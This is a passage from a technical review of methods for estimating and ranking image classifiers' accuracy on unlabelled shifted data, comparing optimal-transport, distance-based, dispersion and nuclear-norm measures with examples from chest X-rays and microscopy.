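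COTT has the lowest error in five of the seven rows, and neither version needs shifted datasets for fitting. But the comparison does not include FD or MMD. The paper's results for two other collections, Entity-13 and Living-17, are less certain because their rows for new varieties share seven identical numbers, which suggests a copying error.

### When the class frequencies change

COTT did worst on CivilComments, where it predicted too many errors. Lu and colleagues explain that class frequencies differ between the source and this target, and that COT treats any such difference as a sign of errors.

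The chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues illustrate the size of this problem. Suppose a classifier learns from data like Mount Sinai's, where 34.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia, and then makes perfect, fully confident predictions at the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. COT must assign "pneumonia" to 34.2% of the new X-rays, so it predicts an error rate of 33% when the true rate is zero. A hospital that knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients could use that figure instead of the rate in the training data.

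Small changes in class frequencies are less harmful. Lu and colleagues resampled their targets to change these frequencies randomly. With ten equally common classes, each class's share would typically have moved about 4 points from 10%. On altered CIFAR-10, the error rose from 2.2 to 2.8 points for COT and from 1.7 to 4.0 points for COTT. COTT was then slightly worse than the better of two versions of ATC. On most of the other targets, COT or COTT still had the lowest error.

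In one radar study, the class frequencies probably do stay the same. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, applied the same two calculations, which they call POT and TPOT. Their detectors distinguish targets from clutter, the echoes from the sea surface, which change with the state of the sea. The data are 71 recordings made over three days by a radar in Yantai, China. The researchers trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70.

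They scored the methods with a balanced MAE, which groups the recordings by true error rate and gives each group equal weight. When the classifier only had to decide whether a target was present, the balanced MAE was 32.2 points for AC, 31.5 for DoC and 27.1 for ATC, but 3.8 for COT and 2.2 for COTT. With five classes (clutter and four kinds of target), it rose to 9.5 points for COT and 6.2 for COTT, and was above 31 for every confidence method.

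These gains are much larger than those on photographs, partly because the balanced score gives more weight to the recordings on which the detectors did badly, where the confidence methods were far too optimistic. The conditions also suited COT. The radar stayed in one place, the targets included fixed buoys, and the researchers added a simulated target themselves. Zang and colleagues say they assume nearly constant class proportions, an assumption that could fail if the radar were moved to a busier shipping lane.

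### Checking the distance of each example

COT uses only the classifier's outputs, which can look normal even when an image is unlike anything in the training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore check how far each target image lies from the training images before they rely on its confidence. The distance of an image is the average distance from its features $f$ to those of its $K = 25$ nearest training images, $n^{(1)}, \dots, n^{(K)}$:

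$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f - n^{(k)}\|.$$

They compute this for source images that the classifier did not train on, and set a limit that 99% of them fall within. They count every target image beyond the limit as misclassified, whatever its confidence. They apply ATC to the rest, so the predicted accuracy is the share of images that are both close enough and confident enough. If 80% of the images pass the confidence test and a quarter of those are too far away, the prediction falls from 80% to 60%.

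The best version gives each class its own distance limit, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over 259 networks for ImageNet and 30 for each of the other tasks. The COT column shows the plain version from an earlier workshop paper, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), which covered only synthetic shifts.

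| Target | DoC | COT | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 38.7 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 3.7 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| RxRx1 (cells) | 7.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
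| PACS (photographs to art) | 55.4 | 12.6 | 46.0 | 26.2 |

The distance check reduced ATC's error on every task except iWildCam, with a median reduction of 30%. The error fell by about a third on one collection of medical slides and by more than half on the other. The check also improved another estimate, which predicts accuracy from how often two networks with different random starting weights agree, reducing its error on Camelyon17 from 5.0 to 3.6 points.

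Roschewitz and Glocker left out regressions on FD and MMD because they assumed that no labelled shifted data were available. In a rough comparison on ImageNet-A, FD was off by 71 points in Guillory and colleagues' tests, while ATC with the distance check was off by 18 on different networks.

COT was the best method in the table on two medical datasets, Camelyon17 and RxRx1, but the worst on a third, PathMNIST, possibly because the mix of tissue types differs between the sites.

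On iWildCam, the distance limits were poor because the labelled source images used to set them lacked some animals. The check also relies on the network misclassifying most distant images. Roschewitz and Glocker suggest that on PACS it may reject too many images, because drawings and paintings are all far from photographs, even when the network classifies them correctly. They argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it, because a low estimate prompts someone to investigate. This is reasonable for an alarm, but a hospital choosing whether to install a classifier can also lose by rejecting a good one.

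### Distances between predicted classes

A shift can move all the features a long way without mixing up the classes. Xie and colleagues therefore ignore the source set and measure how far apart the predicted classes lie in the target. They group the target images by predicted class, find the mean feature vector $\mu_j$ of each group and the mean $\bar\mu$ of all the images, and compute the dispersion score:

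$$S = \log\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\|\mu_j - \bar\mu\|^2\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $m_j$ is the number of images in group $j$. When noise or blur makes the classes hard to distinguish, the groups move closer together and the score falls. A line fitted to labelled shifts then converts the score into a predicted error. Since $m_j$ is a count, doubling a dataset's size raises the score by 0.69 even if nothing else changes, so all the datasets should be the same size.

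Xie and colleagues found that the tightness of each group had almost no relation to accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images.

### Retraining on the classifier's own answers

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, measure distance between the weights of two networks instead of between their features. The steps are:

1. Label the target images with the classifier's own predictions.
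2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network that the classifier started from, and fine-tune it on these images and predicted labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same number of labelled source images.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two copies, $\|\theta_{\text{source}} - \theta_{\text{target}}\|$.

If the target resembles the source, the two copies should learn similar weights, so a large distance between them suggests a high error rate. Like the dispersion score, the projection norm needs a fitted line to turn it into a percentage.

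Xie and colleagues compared both methods directly with FD. The table gives the average R² over three networks in their tests. The last three rows show results for natural shifts.

| Shift | FD | AC | Projection norm | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Altered CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PACS | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Office-31 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
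| Office-Home | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The projection norm did much better than FD on altered images but much worse on PACS and Office-Home. The number of images may be one reason. Yu and colleagues found that R² on altered CIFAR-100 fell from 0.94 with 1,000 images to 0.47 with 100, and some Office-31 domains have fewer than 1,000. The method is also slow. For the largest network, it took almost ten minutes per dataset, while the dispersion score took 11 seconds.

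The projection norm may still be useful in combination with other methods. On altered CIFAR-100, the errors of AC, ATC and three other methods were strongly correlated with one another, but almost uncorrelated with those of the projection norm. Averaging it with ATC raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982, because there was little left to improve. The gain could be larger on a harder task.

Of the four measures, only the dispersion score stayed above 0.8 in every row. This is encouraging, but the figures for natural shifts have the same limits as those in the previous section. Each comes from only 6 or 12 points, and none shows that a line fitted to altered images would predict accuracy well.

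Xie and colleagues also tested datasets in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The dispersion score still had an R² of 0.95 on altered CIFAR-10. But all the datasets in this test were equally unbalanced, so the result does not show that a line fitted to balanced datasets works on unbalanced ones.

The score predicted accuracy poorly on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier. These changes move images firmly into the wrong group and push the groups further apart, so the score rises while accuracy falls.

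### A target that looks closer than the source

The audit of skin-lesion networks in *Decodable but Not Accessible* is a warning for methods that check the distance of each example. Its Mahalanobis distance runs from an image's features $f$ to the centre of the nearest source class:

$$M(f) = \min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts the features on a common scale. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within each class, a difference of 10 in the first feature adds 100 to this squared distance, but the same difference in the second adds 1.

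As the previous section reported, the median of this distance was lower for the target than for the source test images in all 13 networks. A random target image had a larger distance than a random source image only about 40% of the time. The distance to the nearest training images, similar to the one Roschewitz and Glocker use, gave 41%. A distance check would therefore reject few target images, and its prediction would depend almost entirely on the network's confidence on the target images.

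Classifiers trained to separate the two sets of images using the same features reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, so PAD would probably have detected the shift. But the target images did not lie further from the source classes. About 62% of them lay closest to the centre of the largest class, ordinary moles, compared with 53% of the source images, but this explains only part of the result.

The failure may be limited to networks like these, whose training used unlabelled target images and deliberately made the source and target sets hard to tell apart. In an ordinary ResNet-50, distance measures separated the two sets with an average AUC of 0.83, although this was a single network with many more features.

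The audit also tested only whether distance can detect target images, not whether it can predict accuracy. If the networks classified the target images well, a small distance would have been correct. But the audit does show that a small average distance is not enough to conclude that a dataset resembles the source, so a small distance would be unsafe as the only evidence that a classifier will work at a new hospital.

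### What each method assumes

The earlier two-feature example, in which the classifier uses only the horizontal axis, shows how these assumptions differ. The table adds a target in which 90% of the inputs are positive but each class looks the same as before. The predictions assume plenty of data and a classifier whose probabilities are correct on the source. Separation is the quantity inside the logarithm of the dispersion score, divided by the number of inputs.

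| Target | True accuracy | FD | COT | ATC with distance check | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 98% | 0 | 98% | 97% | 4.1 |
| Moved up by 3 | 98% | 9 | 98% | 40% | 4.1 |
| Moved right by 3 | 58% | 9 | 59% | 65% | 1.1 |
| 90% positive | 98% | 3 | 63% | 97% | 1.5 |
| Labels reversed | 2% | 0 | 98% | 97% | 4.1 |

COT's predictions are almost exactly right for both moves, even though FD is the same for both. But COT assumes that class frequencies stay the same, and when they change, its prediction is 35 points too low.

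The distance check assumes that distant examples are misclassified and that confidence is reliable for the others. The first assumption fails for the upward move, which takes many inputs far from the training data without causing any errors. Both assumptions fail for the rightward move. The check's prediction of 65% is much better than the 95% that ATC gives alone, but it comes from rejecting the wrong inputs. The check rejects many positive inputs that the classifier gets right, while most of the misclassified negative ones pass because they now lie among the old positives.

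The dispersion score is reliable only if errors are the only thing that brings the predicted classes closer together. It distinguishes the harmless upward move from the harmful rightward one, but a change in class frequencies lowers it almost as much as the harmful move does. The projection norm is reliable only if a given change in the weights corresponds to the same error rate on the target as on the fitting shifts, and its results on natural shifts give little reason to believe this.

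Like every method that doesn't use target labels, these four cannot detect reversed labels. For the other shifts, the best choice depends on what the user knows about the target. A hospital with reliable figures for how common a disease is among its patients can use COT with those figures. Without them, but with a representative set of labelled source images, ATC with the distance check is safer.

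## Can these methods rank different architectures?

A clinic choosing between several classifiers only needs to know which will be the most accurate on its scans, not the exact accuracy of each. These classifiers often have different architectures (the number, size and type of a network's layers).

A distance between raw inputs cannot rank classifiers that share a source set, because it depends only on the two datasets and is the same for every classifier. If a single regression line converts this distance into a drop in accuracy, the predicted drop is also the same for all of them, so the predictions rank the classifiers by source accuracy. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (Talks, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks with different architectures, trained on the same microscope images of mitochondria, that performed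 similarly on source images but very differently on the same new images. Neither the distance nor source accuracy would have separated them.

### The scale of features is arbitrary

Distances between features do vary from one network to another, but partly for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A network computes each class score as a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Suppose someone multiplies every feature $f_i$ by $c$ and divides every weight $w_i$ in the last layer by $c$. The score stays the same:

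$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{c}\,(c f_i) + b = \sum_i w_i f_i + b.$$

Every prediction is therefore unchanged, and so is the accuracy. But the means are multiplied by $c$ and the covariances by $c^2$, so the linear MMD is multiplied by $c$ and FD by $c^2$. Changing $c$ can therefore turn any non-zero FD into any other positive number.

Nobody rescales networks in order to confuse a regression, but nothing in ordinary training makes two architectures settle on the same scale. Suppose model A has 90% accuracy on the source set and loses 2 points per unit of FD, while model B has 85% and loses 0.2 points per unit. On the same target, FD is 10 with A's features and 40 with B's. Their accuracies there are

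$$0.90 - 0.02 \times 10 = 0.70 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85 - 0.002 \times 40 = 0.77.$$

A is the worse model, even though it has the smaller distance and the higher source accuracy. Only the two separate lines rank the models correctly, and fitting them requires running both models on labelled fitting shifts.

Even then, the lines have to be accurate. In Guillory and colleagues' experiments, regressions on FD were off by about 11 points on average on natural shifts. If the errors for A and B were independent and normally distributed with that average size, the predictions would put A first about 36% of the time. Errors shared by both models do less harm, because two predictions that are both 10 points too high are still in the right order.

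Dividing FD by the total variance of the source features would remove its dependence on the scale $c$, and PAD barely depends on $c$ anyway. But a distance that doesn't depend on scale can still depend on features that the network computes but doesn't use. Suppose one feature detects the hospital's name printed in the corner of an X-ray, and the last layer gives this feature a weight of zero. Removing the feature would not change any prediction, but it could reduce PAD from 2 to 0 if the images were otherwise alike. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have the highest and lowest possible PAD.

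### Twelve networks in one plot

Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of their twelve networks, and also plotted the drop in accuracy against distance for all twelve together. In the plot covering all the test shifts, FD and MMD seemed to contain almost no information about the drop. The correlations were considerably higher when they plotted only ResNet-18, as one would expect if each network has its own scale.

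PAD and the domain classifier's AUC had higher correlations than FD and MMD in the pooled plots, but they predicted accuracy worse once each network had its own line. The correlations may be higher because both measures have a fixed range and hardly depend on feature scale, so a given value means roughly the same thing in every network. This is an inference, because Guillory and colleagues did not test the effect of rescaling.

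A pooled plot mixes differences between networks with differences between datasets, so a high correlation in it would not prove that a measure can rank networks. The average drop on natural shifts was between 20 and 26 points for each of the twelve networks, so differences between the datasets probably account for most of the variation.

The narrow range of drops also explains why source accuracy is a strong baseline. The networks' average drops differed by at most 6 points, so a network that beat another by more than 6 points on ImageNet also had higher average accuracy across the natural shifts. A distance could only have helped to order networks whose ImageNet accuracies were within 6 points of each other.

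### Thousands of networks on the same targets

A direct test of ranking compares many networks on one target at a time. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), did this with about 12,000 networks. They used three image collections, each divided into domains: handwritten digits rotated by different angles, photographs from different datasets (VLCS), and pictures in different styles (PACS). For each choice of training domains, they trained networks with 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and tested them on the remaining domains.

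They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the networks' error on a given target, and averaged it over the targets. They also combined each measure with source error in a regression,

$$\hat\varepsilon_T = \alpha\,\varepsilon_S + \beta\,d,$$

where $d$ is the measure. In one version, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were the same for every target, and in the other they were fitted separately for each. In the table, the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is the quantity that PAD approximates, and entropy is the average entropy of a network's predictions on the target.

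| Measure | Alone | With source error, same rule for all targets | With source error, separate rule for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.71 | – | – |
| $\mathcal{H}$-divergence | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| MMD (Gaussian kernel) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Entropy on the target | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

None of the distances ranked networks nearly as well as source error did. The figures may overstate the distances' performance, because Vedantam and colleagues selected the best version of each type of measure and reversed its sign where necessary to make the correlation positive. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence barely depends on the scale of the features but did worse than MMD, so an arbitrary scale cannot be the only problem.

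Under a single rule for all targets, adding any of the three distances in the table to source error made the ranking worse than using source error alone. This is probably because the regression also had to account for some targets being harder than others. Distance may help with that, but the resulting weight $\beta$ is wrong for comparing networks on the same target. Simply adding the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence to source error, as the theoretical bound does, gave a correlation of only 0.03. Another version of MMD based on means and covariances improved on source error under a single rule, but only from 0.71 to 0.73.

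With a separate rule for each target, every distance improved on source error, and MMD raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.83. Distances therefore contain some information that source error lacks. But fitting a separate rule requires the true error of many networks on that target, and anyone who has the labels to measure those errors can rank the networks directly.

The study also helps explain why the bound ranks networks so badly. The bound's $\lambda$ term was small, which means one classifier could have done well on both the source and the target. The divergence was large because the source and target features were easy to tell apart, which had little to do with whether the classifier worked.

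Entropy was the only measure that beat source error on its own, and only on the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.85 against 0.74 for source error. On the two collections with natural shifts, source error had the higher correlation, with 0.63 against 0.56 on VLCS and 0.73 against 0.66 on PACS. Rotation is a synthetic shift, so this is another good result on synthetic shifts that did not carry over to natural ones.

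These experiments compared training settings rather than architectures. Vedantam and colleagues used one small architecture for all the digits and one much larger architecture for all the photographs. Networks with different architectures also differ in the number and meaning of their features, which should make their distances even harder to compare. On the other hand, some of the random settings may have produced poor networks, which are easy to identify from their source error. A clinic choosing between finished products would probably find their source accuracies much closer together.

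### One regressor for many models

MetaEvaluator, the method of Pham and colleagues, is designed for models that were not available when its regressor was fitted. It combines a function shared by all models with a context vector of 512 numbers specific to each model. In the earlier example, the shared function could be $\hat a = u - v\,d$, where $d$ is FD. Model A's context would be $u = 0.90$ and $v = 0.02$, and model B's would be $u = 0.85$ and $v = 0.002$. The context can therefore correct for the scale of a model's features. MetaEvaluator's actual shared function is a small neural network that takes three distances instead of one.

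MetaEvaluator treats each model as a separate task, with its own meta-dataset, and learns as follows:

1. Collect a pool of reference models. Run each one on many labelled synthetic datasets and record the three distances and the true accuracy.
2. In the inner loop, take one reference model at a time and adjust its context vector to reduce the prediction error on some of these datasets. Keep the shared function fixed.
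3. In the outer loop, adjust the shared function to reduce the error on other synthetic datasets, averaged over all the reference models. Keep the context vectors fixed.
4. Repeat both loops up to 100 times.
5. For a new model, start a new context vector and adjust it in a few steps on labelled synthetic datasets. Then measure the model's distances to the unlabelled target and predict its accuracy.

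The synthetic data consist of about 2.5 million generated images and 3.4 million examples of Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. For Text2SQL, Pham and colleagues used GPT-5 to help build databases from real tables. They varied how complex the queries were and phrased each question in several ways, from formal to deliberately vague. They drew 30,000 datasets of 10,000 examples each from the whole collection. Generating and checking the data cost less than $1,000.

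On Text2SQL, the average error was 3.7 points, close to the 3.8 on images, while the best competing method had an error of 9.6. Pham and colleagues also tested five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using only their text answers. A separate network turned the answers into vectors, so all five models shared a feature space. The error was 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the next best method.

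The context vector seems to account for much of this accuracy. MAML, a standard method of learning from many tasks, adjusts all the regressor's weights for each new model. With the same data and distances, its error was 11.6 points, compared with 3.3 for adjusting only the context vector. The best other alternative had an error of 8.2 points.

MetaEvaluator needs labels, although Pham and colleagues call it label-free. The target data can be unlabelled, but step 5 requires labelled synthetic data for the same task. Fitting a separate line for each model also requires this data, so MetaEvaluator mainly saves time. It evaluates a new model in one or two minutes, compared with about three hours for two methods that retrain a model each time. MetaEvaluator also compares the target data with the model's original training data, which a clinic may not be able to get from the company that sells the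 model.

The errors also depend on how many of the test architectures are in the reference pool. The average error was 3.1 points when the pool contained at least three quarters of them, and 7.5 points when it contained less than a quarter. For a new architecture, 7.5 points is probably the better guide.

It is also unclear how well the method works on natural shifts. The Text2SQL targets included BIRD and Spider 2.0, established collections that were not made by altering the source data. For images, Pham and colleagues describe the tests only as transfers between unseen sources and targets, so it is hard to tell how many involved natural shifts.

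Finally, the study reports only MAE, not rank correlations. If the errors for two models were independent and normally distributed with an MAE of 3.8 points, MetaEvaluator would misorder the models 7% of the time when their true accuracies were 10 points apart and 38% of the time when they were 2 points apart. The ranking would be better if the method tended to make the same error for every model on a given target, but the study does not report whether it does.

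### Confidence and variety of answers

Another approach to ranking uses the models' outputs instead of their features. All classifiers for the same task give probabilities for the same classes, so there is no need to compare feature spaces. But confidence has an arbitrary scale of its own. Doubling all the class scores doesn't change the most probable class for any image, so accuracy stays the same, but in a two-class task it raises a probability of 70% to 84%. Average confidence (AC) can therefore rank an overconfident model above a more accurate one.

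Deng and colleagues add a second signal, which they call dispersity: how evenly a model's answers are spread over the classes. After a shift, a failing model often gives too many images the same label. The measure that ranked models best overall in their tests, the nuclear norm, combines both signals. Let $P$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $k$ classes, containing the predicted probabilities. The normalised score is

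$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values. These numbers measure how much the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If every row is the same, only one of them is above zero.

For example, suppose a classifier has to label four images as cats or dogs. It scores 1 if it labels two images as cats and two as dogs, and is certain of every label. It scores 0.71 if it is certain that all four are cats, and 0.5 if it gives every image a probability of 50% for each class. AC would be 100% in the first two cases.

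Deng and colleagues tested 12 measures on large groups of models with many architectures. The ImageNet group included 180 publicly available classifiers and 90 models trained on images with text. The table gives the Spearman correlation between six of the measures and true performance, averaged over six targets for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10. "Class frequencies" measures how far the frequencies of the predicted classes are from equal.

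| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| ATC | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| DoC | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Class frequencies | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| COT | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The nuclear norm was the most consistent measure, though not the best in every column. Its advantage over ATC and DoC was largest on Camelyon17. It also needs no source data or fitting. The CIFAR-10 averages are a little uncertain because four of the confidence measures have identical correlations on two targets, which suggests a copying error.

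The comparison does not include source accuracy on its own, the obvious alternative. ATC and DoC both use source accuracy in their predictions, which may explain their correlations of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the source. The study therefore shows that the nuclear norm ranks models better than other output-based measures, but not that it ranks them better than source accuracy alone.

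A rare disease creates a more serious problem for the nuclear norm. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, as in the Indiana data. A perfect, fully confident classifier would score only 0.77, because nearly all its answers are "no pneumonia". A program that chose each answer by coin toss and reported it with full confidence would score 1, so it would rank above the perfect classifier. The measure still worked well on iWildCam, where some animals are much more common than others, so unequal classes are not always this harmful. But a clinic should not use it to choose a classifier for a rare condition without correcting for how common the condition is.

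### Consistency under small changes

Segmentation models, which outline structures in medical images by labelling every pixel, present a similar problem because most pixels are often background. Talks and colleagues found that the nuclear norm hardly ranked them at all, with an average Spearman correlation with performance of 0.20 for 15 models that outline mitochondria and 0.17 for seven that outline cell nuclei. Existing ranking measures worked well on one of the mitochondria datasets when the task was only to decide whether a patch contained a mitochondrion, so the microscope images themselves were not the problem.

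Talks and colleagues instead rank models by how little their answers change when the image changes slightly. They run each model once on the original image and once after adding a little noise, then compute

$$1 - \frac{\text{pixels whose label changed}}{\text{pixels labelled as part of the structure in either run}}.$$

If 100 pixels belong to the structure in at least one of the runs and 10 of them change, the score is 0.9. The score leaves out pixels that are background in both runs so that the background doesn't dominate the result. The idea is that a model suited to the new images should separate the classes by a wide margin, so small changes should rarely move a pixel across the boundary between classes.

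With this score, the average correlation was 0.83 for mitochondria and 0.82 for nuclei. Randomly switching off some of the network's features, instead of adding noise to the image, worked about equally well. The method also ranked eight models, with several different architectures, on scans from a public competition to outline 42 structures in the jaw, including the teeth. The correlation there was 0.96. These scans came from a different institution than the training data, so the shift was natural.

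However, a model can be consistently wrong. One that labels every pixel as background, or as part of the structure, changes few of its answers and gets a high score. The method also had trouble with models that had kept training on their own predictions for the target. On one dataset, some of these models consistently outlined the wrong structures, and the correlation fell to 0.24.

### Choosing a chest X-ray model

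*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) is the closest study to the clinic's problem. It ranked six large pretrained models by how well they would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a collection of X-rays that none of the models had trained on. Three other collections served as source sets, one at a time.

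Their score builds on an earlier method called SUDO, which estimates how well a model separates the sick from the healthy:

1. Sort the target X-rays by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Label every X-ray in one group "healthy", add an equal number of source X-rays that really show pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on the model's features to separate the two. Measure its AUC on other labelled source X-rays.
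3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add healthy source X-rays, and repeat.
4. Subtract the second AUC from the first.

If everyone in the group is healthy, the classifier in step 2 learns from correct labels and should do well. The classifier in step 3 has to separate healthy X-rays from other healthy X-rays and learns little about the disease, so the difference is large. If half the group is sick, both sets of labels are equally wrong and the difference is near zero. A good model produces groups that consist mostly of one class, so the final score combines the sizes of the differences across groups.

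The table compares ranking the models by this score, using ten groups, with ranking them by their AUC on held-out source X-rays. For each ranking, it gives the Spearman correlation with the true AUC on PadChest. In half the tests, the models compared each X-ray with written descriptions of pneumonia and of its absence. In the other half, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's features, using source labels.

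| Source set | Prediction method | SUDO-based score | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Descriptions | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Trained classifier | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| NIH | Descriptions | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| NIH | Trained classifier | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| CheXpert | Descriptions | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Trained classifier | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Both approaches ranked the models well, but source AUC did better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. The differences are also small in terms of rank. With six models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.94, and moving one model two places lowers it to 0.83. One of the six, a general-purpose model with no medical specialisation, came last in all three tests with a trained classifier, which made part of the ranking easy.

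Larrea and colleagues argue that their score is most useful when labelled source data are scarce. They reduced the number of held-out source X-rays and repeated the ranking 20 times with trained classifiers. With 50 X-rays from CheXpert, the average correlation was 0.88 for their score and 0.71 for source AUC. With 50 from MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.68 for their score and 0.61 for source AUC. But they kept the source training data at full size, which for MIMIC-CXR was about 30,000 labelled X-rays, and someone with that many labels would have no reason to hold out only 50. The CheXpert result is more realistic because that source set had only 563 labelled X-rays.

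The experiment also used target labels, which a clinic would not have. Before computing the score, Larrea and colleagues used these labels to select PadChest images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source set. They describe this as an experimental control that the method does not require. But they had also raised the share of pneumonia in the NIH source set from 1.3% to 30%, because otherwise most groups would have contained no cases. A clinic where pneumonia is rare would have the same problem with its own scans and could not correct it this way.
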